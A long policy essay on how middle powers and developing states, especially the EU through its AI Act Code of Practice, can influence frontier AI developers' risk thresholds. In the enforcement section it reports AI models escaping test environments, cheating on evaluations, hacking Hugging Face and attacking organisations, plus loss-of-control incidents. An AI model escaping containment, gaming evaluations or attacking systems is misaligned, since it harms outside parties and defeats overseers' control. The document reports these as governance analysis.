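# What leverage middle powers and developing states have over the risk thresholds of frontier AI developers

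## Who sets frontier AI risk thresholds, and what leverage over them means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Almost all of them are American or Chinese. Several publish a safety framework, a document that describes the dangers the company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes able to cause them. The core of the framework is its risk thresholds, the stated levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, withhold a model or stop work on it.

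A badly set threshold would harm people far outside the two countries where the developers are based, and most of those people's governments have no part in choosing it. Middle powers and developing states are both in this position. A middle power is a state or bloc that has substantial economic or diplomatic weight but hosts no frontier developer. Scholars of international relations define the term in several ways, but the lack of a frontier developer is what matters for thresholds. The EU counts as a middle power here, since its leading AI company, Mistral, trails the frontier. So does Britain, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. A developing state is a low- or middle-income state without a frontier developer, and some, such as India and Brazil, are also middle powers. How much these states can do about a foreign company's thresholds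 depends on their bargaining power.

### A threshold in practice

Google, for example, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026). A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the expected additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI, is "at severe scale". The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, finds no detailed description of "severe scale", in words or in numbers.

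Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release. For each critical level, it also sets an alert threshold, an early warning that starts an analysis and a response plan. Once a model reaches the critical level itself, Google recommends how strongly to secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. For CBRN uplift level 1, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Staff develop and test safeguards such as monitoring and user verification, then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model to outside users only after an "appropriate governance function" within the company accepts the safety case.

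A developer's acceptance criteria are its rules for that last decision, and Google's leave it a lot of discretion. Google may consider whether a rival's public model already has the same capability with weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk. It may accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For misuse risks such as weapons, the condition about safeguards covers only external deployment, so Google may keep developing the model and using it internally. An outsider who wanted to change Google's behaviour could therefore try to change either the threshold or what happens when a model crosses it.

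### Who decides

Frontier AI risk thresholds are mostly set by company executives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. Each company picks its own figures. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures for malicious use are one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

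Few people inside the companies can overrule their leaders. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders may override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. Companies also change their own commitments. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. The month before, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

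American governments have begun to play a part in setting risk thresholds. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice likewise requires measurable risk tiers and lets companies define them. A statutory definition need not change a company's existing policy. Anthropic put similar figures into a separate compliance framework, and noted there that its older Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for something far more extreme, such as existential threats. The federal government has gone further than the states. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a new Anthropic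 model within days of its release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that most risk management remains voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of it into legal duties.

### Whom the developers consult

Companies came closest to promising governments a say in their thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to voluntary commitments. The UK government published these as guidance in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more companies have since joined. Paragraph II, as reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, says companies should define their thresholds with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A note defines the home government as the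 government of the country where the company is headquartered.

"As appropriate" lets the company judge when it wants a government's view. The definition of home government weakens other governments' claim more, because it covers only the American government for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Some middle powers are home governments of AI developers (France of Mistral, South Korea of Naver and Samsung, Canada of Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates of G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), but none of those developers is at the frontier. Paragraph VIII mentions governments in general, but commits companies only to explain "how, if at all," they involve them.

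The same paragraph II offers one indirect route to leverage. It says thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the developer's home government has joined, so a middle power that persuaded Washington to sign an agreement on thresholds would gain a claim on American developers, though their compliance would be voluntary. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work towards shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that when experts met at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the different types of threshold still had no universally accepted definitions.

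*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the written safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria it drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers made the first scores and two more checked them for consistency. One criterion covers consultation on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To score well on it, a framework needs a structured process for public input and some conditions under which the company must seek regulators' views.

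Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for references to "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums". Neither phrase mentions a regulator or the public, so even 10% looks generous. Version 3.1 of Google's framework still contains both phrases, along with a statement that the company "may engage" governments where appropriate.

These scores measure only companies' written frameworks, so a company that talked to officials every week could still score zero if its framework did not mention those talks. The study also used Anthropic's policy as it stood before a rewrite in February 2026. On another criterion in the same study, sharing information with industry peers and government bodies, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% and Amazon 75%. So some companies have committed in writing to share information with governments, but not to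 ask them how much risk is tolerable.

Later scoring gives little reason to think this has changed. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about consultation on tolerable risk, so it can't directly update the earlier zeros. According to the index, Meta draws on "engagements with governments" when it works out which threats to plan for. This gives governments some input on which dangers count, but no visible input on where to set risk thresholds. Members of the public seem to want broader involvement. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, participants in a public consultation generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, though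 they disagreed about how.

### Five levels of influence

A state can change a developer's conduct a great deal without changing its risk thresholds. The word "influence" can refer to either effect, so it helps to separate five levels.

1. Deployment terms, the conditions on how a developer offers a finished model, or how people use it, in a given territory. An example would be a rule that a chatbot must check the age of its users in that country.
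2. Disclosure and procedure. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it.
3. Which risks need a threshold. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation, a threat that METR does not list among those covered by version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A state that got a developer to add such a category would have influence at this level.
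4. Where the threshold lies. A state would reach this level if it got OpenAI to treat fifty deaths as severe harm, in place of thousands, and to redraw its capability lines to match.
5. Whether the developer proceeds once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's first policy contained a promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A state that induced the company to restore that promise, and to keep it when the moment came, would have influence at the highest level.

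Levels 4 and 5 differ from the lower levels because a developer can rarely confine their effects to one country. It can switch a chatbot off in Jakarta and leave it on in Chicago, but once it has trained a dangerous model, a thief or a terrorist can use it against people in either place. Influence at a lower level may still do more good. An age check, for example, may protect more people this year than a better threshold for biological weapons. Influence at a lower level can also lead to influence at a higher one. If a company has to publish its risk tolerance, outsiders can see when the company loosens it, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues give for wanting explicit tolerances.

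### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by making refusal worse for it than agreement. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side has if they reach no agreement. The side that would lose less if talks failed can hold out for more. A developer in dispute with a small country can leave and keep selling everywhere else, while the country can use a rival's model, use a model with freely downloadable weights, or go without.

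The developer must also believe the threat. A ban on a popular model hurts hospitals, programmers and students in the country that imposes it, and a company that expects the government to give in after a month will wait. Governments can make their threats more credible by arranging a substitute in advance, by writing penalties into law so that ministers cannot easily waive them, or by having carried out such a threat before.

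Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, traces to Albert Hirschman's work of 1945 the idea that when one country needs a trading relationship much more than the other, the less dependent country can turn the difference into political power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined this in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by distinguishing sensitivity, how much a country suffers before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, how much it still suffers afterwards. A health service that runs on an American model is highly sensitive to a cut-off, but whether it is vulnerable depends on how good the replacement is and how soon it can be running.

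Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. A state with jurisdiction over a central node, such as a payment system or an internet exchange, can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) and collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Akimitsu finds the use of frontier models spread over about a dozen providers, while a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country in a dispute with one developer can therefore switch to another, but a developer that lost access to those chips would have no other source of them. Switching helps the country less if its dispute is with the US government, which has jurisdiction over many of the providers.

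A host country's leverage over a foreign investor also changes over time. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described this change, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. The standard cases are mines and oilfields. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host has to offer low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has dug a mine, which it cannot move, the host can demand better terms. The bargain shifts less towards the host if the asset wears out quickly, if the company can move it, or if it is worthless without a steady supply of parts and know-how from abroad. All three conditions are relevant to data centres.

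### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit worldwide, of which 2%, or $400 million, comes from Country M. The government of M threatens to ban the developer's models unless the developer meets its demand, which could be any of three things.

M could ask for reports and inspections, which would cost the developer $15 million a year. It could ask for a local version that meets its own stricter threshold. The developer would then spend $10 million a year on engineering and release each new model in M some months late, losing a tenth of its profit there, or $40 million. Or M could ask the developer to apply the stricter threshold worldwide. The same delay would then cost the developer a tenth of its worldwide profit, or $2 billion, as customers switched to rivals.

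Agreeing pays if the cost is smaller than $400 million multiplied by the chance that M really imposes the ban.

| What M asks for (invented figures) | Level | Yearly cost to the developer | Chance of a ban above which agreeing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and inspections | 2 | $15 million | 3.75% |
| A local version | 1 | $50 million | 12.5% |
| A stricter threshold worldwide | 4 | $2 billion | none: the cost is five times the market |

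A fairly weak threat is enough to get the paperwork or the local version. But M can't change the worldwide threshold by threatening a ban, even if it fully intends to impose one, because leaving would cost the developer only $400 million. This is why developers usually give way on levels 1 and 2 first. It also suggests that they will offer a local version when a government asks for more.

Let *s* be the market's share of the developer's worldwide profit, *d* the share of that profit the developer would lose by moving its threshold, and *p* the probability of the ban. If M refuses to accept a local version, moving the threshold worldwide pays only when *p* × *s* is greater than *d*. In the example, *s* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.10, so moving the threshold would not pay even if the ban were certain.

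Adding more countries to the ban would raise *s*. If the ban were certain, M would need enough partners to bring the total above 10% of the developer's profit, which means more than five markets of its size. If the developer saw only an even chance that the group would hold together, more than ten such markets would be needed.

A fall in *d* would help M more. Most of the $2 billion is business lost to rivals, and the developer would keep much of it if they had to observe the same threshold. If *d* dropped to 1%, M could succeed alone, provided the developer thought a ban more likely than not. Developers say that competition holds them back. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, names six companies whose frameworks allow for the risk that competitors' models pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified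 its rewrite of February 2026 mainly as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. Companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but it may be true. If it is, a rule that binds all developers needs far less leverage behind it than a demand on one developer.

The local version could also become too expensive. Companies sometimes adopt EU rules worldwide because one standard costs them less than several, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. This is easy to imagine with reports, since a developer that has written one for a regulator can publish it everywhere at almost no cost. It is harder to imagine with thresholds, because in the example, engineering for the local version would have to cost more than $1.96 billion a year before the worldwide threshold became cheaper.

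The developer's costs also depend on timing. A stricter threshold costs almost nothing while no model is close to it, so a company may readily agree to one and regret it two years later. The companies whose pause pledges the Future of Life Institute found weakened or void now have the most capable models. A state that wins a promise early still needs leverage later, when keeping the promise starts to cost the developer money.

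The example so far assumes that M can withhold only access to its own customers. If M supplied something the developer needed to train models and could not replace, cutting off that supply would put the whole $20 billion at risk. Even a 10% chance of a cut-off would then make the developer consider a $2 billion concession, because the expected loss would be just as large. But such a threat would also threaten the developer's home government, which can retaliate in ways a company cannot. If the developer expects M to back down under that pressure, it will put the chance of a cut-off well below 10%.

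## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has far more to bargain with than Country M in the worked example. About 450 million people live in its single market, and its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, wherever the company is based. For the most capable models, the Act requires companies to run evaluations, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have to comply with the Act either way.

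The EU has at least as good a chance as any other middle power of changing a frontier developer's thresholds by regulating its own market. The Code gives the EU influence over which dangers a company must plan for and what it must document, but lets the company decide how much risk is too much.

### Which models the rules cover

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

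Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. If training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion additions and multiplications), the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and a company that disagrees has to argue otherwise. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category. Governments chose this threshold, but it only determines which companies have duties, and a company may continue after its model crosses it.

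The compute threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Reading reports on that many models would leave the regulator less time for the few at the frontier. The experts ask the Commission to update the compute threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

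### How a company reaches a decision under the Code

A signatory must first write a safety framework, and finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

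The company then identifies the risks its model could pose. Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter specifies four that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it much easier to design or obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix mentions deception, self-replication and models that improve AI systems on their own.
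- Cyber offence, meaning help with large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A company must also look for further systemic risks, and the Code suggests possibilities, from major accidents to concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

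Measure 4.1 then requires the company to define tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that emerge later.

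In an example with invented figures, a developer measures biological capability with a test on which trained virologists score 40%, and sets its tiers at 40%, 70% and 90%. A new model that scores 65% has reached the first tier. If the lowest tier were 70%, the same model would have reached none, and the tiers would still be measurable with at least one unreached. The margin added for possible error matters as much. A ten-point margin would put the model above 70%, while a four-point margin would leave it just below. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size.

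The Code requires a company to define at least one risk tier that its model hasn't reached, but this rule doesn't limit how high the tiers can be set. When a model reaches the top tier, the company must add another above it, and can then go ahead if it judges that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

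Before the company releases a model, Measure 7.2 requires it to write a report justifying its finding that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and describe how the company made the decision. The company sends the report to the AI Office but doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

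### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

| Part of the decision | Fixed by the Code | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four specified risks, and a process for finding others | Which other risks count as systemic |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | The tests, the scores and the number of tiers |
| Safety margin | There must be one | Its size |
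| Acceptable risk | Written criteria and a justification | How much risk is acceptable |
| Release | Only if the risk is acceptable | The finding that it is |
| Outside input | A description of whether and how it affects decisions | Whether to seek it |

On the five-level scale, the Code has clear force at level 2 (disclosure and procedure) and level 3 (which risks need a threshold). At level 4, it controls the form of a threshold but lets the company decide where to set it. Measure 4.2 forbids a company to proceed in some circumstances, which resembles influence at level 5, but the company itself decides whether those circumstances have arisen.

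The tiers constrain providers less than CSET suggests. CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that they must choose it in advance and so can't adjust it to suit a release. Measure 1.3, however, lets a company update its framework if it records what changed and why. A company could therefore loosen a tier before a launch, but the record would still be useful because it would give the AI Office a written explanation to question.

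The AI Office could also read the Code more strictly. The tiers must be "appropriate", and the framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If one developer's tier for cyberattacks was much laxer than its competitors', the Office could argue that the developer met neither standard. Having signed the Code would not be enough of a defence, because its opening section states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission would need people who could win this technical argument with the developer.

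The Code's provision on outside input (the last row of the table) has almost the same loophole as the Seoul commitments. A signatory must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, so a company that consults no government can comply by saying so.

Governments outside the EU get even less information. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The full documents go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. Countries such as Brazil or Kenya would have to rely on any published summaries, or on whatever the Office judged it could share.

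### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller developers from middle powers, such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Signing gave companies legal certainty and less paperwork. It also required few new kinds of commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all adopted frameworks with capability thresholds by May 2024.

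xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, so xAI has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

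Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the Code. In bargaining, signatories can point to the Chinese companies' absence to argue that a stricter threshold would hand customers to rivals. In principle, the Act removes any such advantage for non-signatories inside the EU, where they have the same legal duties, but it can't do so elsewhere.

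### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which gave companies a year to adapt. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Later models, including all the newest frontier models, are already subject to enforcement.

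The Commission can demand documents, require access to models for evaluation, order providers to correct failures or reduce risks, and impose fines, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

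Suppose the developer in the worked example, with its $20 billion of profit, has a turnover of $80 billion. The largest fine would be $2.4 billion, more than the $2 billion a year it would lose by adopting a stricter threshold worldwide. But it would pay the fine once and lose the $2 billion every year, so it would adopt the threshold only if it expected further fines. Exclusion from the EU market is a stronger threat. If the EU supplied a fifth of the developer's profit, exclusion would cost $4 billion a year, and the developer would gain by adopting the stricter threshold if it thought exclusion was otherwise more likely than not.

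On these invented figures, the EU could change a worldwide threshold alone, but it would first have to demand a particular threshold, and the Code does not do so.

The AI Office may also have too few people to frame one. The unit that will use the new powers has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and recruiting fast.

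#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. More than thirty providers received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes a parallel set of questions on copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the Office's voluntary talks.

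Two incidents that summer had given the Commission a reason to hurry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

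On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. The tone had been softer in the summer, when an official promised providers a "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

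OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, who said in Dublin in October that requests under the Act covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

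In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. These are demands at level 2, and in the questions made public so far, the Commission does not challenge where a company has set a risk threshold.

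On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

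The investigations would depend on whether the Act's exemption for research covers the two incidents, both of which happened during tests. The answer would have large consequences for thresholds. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that its duties fall on "providers", companies that place a model on the EU market. A model that a company never intends to sell may therefore escape both definitions, however dangerous it is.

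According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think there is a way around this, because the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this view, since it commits signatories to managing risk along "the entire model lifecycle" and Measure 4.2 covers development. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law it helps companies follow.

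If the Commission's interpretation is rejected, the Act will apply most clearly when a model goes on sale. By then the developer will have trained it and perhaps used it internally for months, and it could already have been stolen or escaped human control. Influence over release would still be valuable, but influence over whether to continue training would depend on companies having signed the Code.

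### Whether thresholds moved

Comparing companies' frameworks from before and after the Code's publication in July 2025 shows what changed, but not, by itself, whether the Code caused the changes. Companies revise these documents anyway. Google, for example, has published a new version every seven to nine months since May 2024. Some companies may also have adjusted their frameworks before the Code was published, since they could monitor its drafting for nine months.

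The clearest changes are in which risks have thresholds. In September 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, in version 3.0 of its framework. Google said the level built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people. The Code could also have contributed, because the approaching legal duty might have led Google to finish that work sooner.

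The harmful-manipulation tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework are stronger evidence of an EU effect. The framework also serves California's SB 53, which could also have prompted the tiers. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only weapons, crimes and cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The Code requires developers to address manipulation, so Anthropic most likely wrote those tiers to comply with the Code.

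OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the problem through other policies. The final Code, published three months later, required every signatory to have risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed it and has since published a separate compliance framework, without having to restore persuasion to the Preparedness Framework.

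Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, resembles the Code in procedure too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a GovAI staff member, describes a new five-step process that ends with a "risk acceptance determination". The Code's fourth commitment has nearly the same name, "systemic risk acceptance determination". The post links the clearer structure to Google's regulatory obligations, though Google released this version without a press release, so the company has explained little publicly.

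Version 3.1 also introduced the protection that Google recommends against insiders and well-resourced groups, which includes background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and simulated attacks. The Code requires companies to plan for threats from insiders and non-state attackers, and lists background checks and simulated attacks among its security measures. The additions in version 3.1 substantially change what Google does when a model crosses a threshold, but the threshold is the same as before.

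One addition in version 3.1 of Google's framework, "tracked capability levels", comes close to level 4. They trigger a lighter process at a lower level of harm. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons closely matches the existing critical level, except that the expected harm is "significant" rather than "severe". This gives Google an earlier threshold, and having several tiers fits Measure 4.1. But the GovAI staff member's post reports no change to the critical level, and the framework doesn't explain how "significant" differs from "severe", so an outsider can't tell how much sooner Google would now act.

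Other signatories loosened their commitments. xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter on 31 July 2025 and dropped its draft thresholds in August, although Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers. It may have given the AI Office a fuller document than the one it published, but the Code did not make it keep thresholds in the published version.

Anthropic had also signed the Code, yet in February 2026 it weakened its pledge to pause, citing competition. This is the most direct evidence at level 5, and it counts against the idea that the Code holds developers to their strictest promises. A company with two documents can satisfy the regulator with one and stay free to weaken its promises in the other. Google has avoided this split, a choice the GovAI staff member's post tentatively welcomes.

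Google's single framework has a different weakness. Its condition about safeguards against misuse leaves out internal development and use, which Measure 4.2 covers. Google could reconcile its framework with the measure by judging the risk of internal use acceptable, which the Code allows.

Based on the documents, the Code probably led at least one developer to add a category of risk, and it may have shaped Google's procedures and security. No company has publicly tightened an existing threshold for catastrophic risk and cited the Code as its reason.

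### The Brussels effect

A change that a company makes for the EU matters more to the rest of the world if the company also adopts it elsewhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 and set out five conditions for the effect in a book of the same name (2020). The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Finally, the company's conduct must be indivisible, meaning that it can't keep a separate standard for the EU at a reasonable cost.

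The EU easily meets the condition about market size. Companies can't escape the Act by moving their offices, because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever the seller is based. The EU's capacity to enforce is doubtful while it has 36 people to oversee the best-funded laboratories in the world. Strictness is a more basic problem at level 4, because the Code sets no standard for where a threshold should be, so the EU has none to spread.

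Most of the dispute is about whether developers can limit their compliance with the Code to the EU market. Christoph (2026) argues that a company's paperwork can differ by market while the model stays the same. A developer can write a report for the AI Office and give other governments nothing. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the Code's measures affect the model itself. CSET agrees, arguing that training a model with more than 10^25 operations costs so much that no company is likely to build a separate one just to avoid the Act.

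Whether the Code also protects people outside the EU depends on the measure. Security is hard to limit to one market, because a developer that protects a model's weights to comply with the Code has protected them for everyone. Test results also apply outside the EU. If an evaluation required by the Code shows that a model can help to make a pathogen, the developer knows this about the model it sells in India too, and would find it awkward to ignore.

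Safeguards around the model are easier to vary by territory. The Code's examples include filtering what users type and what the model answers, limiting access to vetted users, and releasing a model in stages, and a company can do all of these in one territory and not in another. CSET's point about training costs is correct but doesn't apply here, because the company can put different filters around the same model. It can also release the model later in the EU, as the developer in the worked example does in Country M.

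Measure 4.2 requires a developer to withhold a model with unacceptable risks from the market as necessary, but "the market" here means the EU market. A developer might therefore keep the model out of the EU and sell it elsewhere, in which case Europeans would lose access to the product but still be exposed to its risks. The wording about development and use might prevent this, but only if EU law reaches conduct outside the EU market.

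The compliance frameworks are the best available evidence on the dispute, and they favour Christoph's position. Anthropic and OpenAI found it practical to write separate documents for regulators and leave their main policies in place. But each wrote its compliance framework with both California and the EU in mind, so writing one for every market may be too burdensome. Google's tougher security supports Iradukunda's position if the Code contributed to it. The dispute is mostly about levels 2 and 3 and about safeguards. The EU hasn't set a stricter threshold, and neither position covers how it would export one.

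### Whether strict enforcement could last

The EU could try to set a risk threshold itself, either by revising the Code or by rejecting a company's tiers as inappropriate. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that burdensome enforcement would survive American pressure. Most frontier signatories are American, so a demand that cost them billions would soon become a dispute with Washington, which can threaten European exports unrelated to AI. The Commission would then have to weigh a safer threshold for one company against losses for many others. A developer that expected this would take the threat of exclusion less seriously, even though the Act allows it.

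Those who want full enforcement think the risk of holding back is greater. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories point to models with dangerous hacking abilities and to loss-of-control incidents in which AI systems attacked European IT systems. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that enforcement would benefit European companies.

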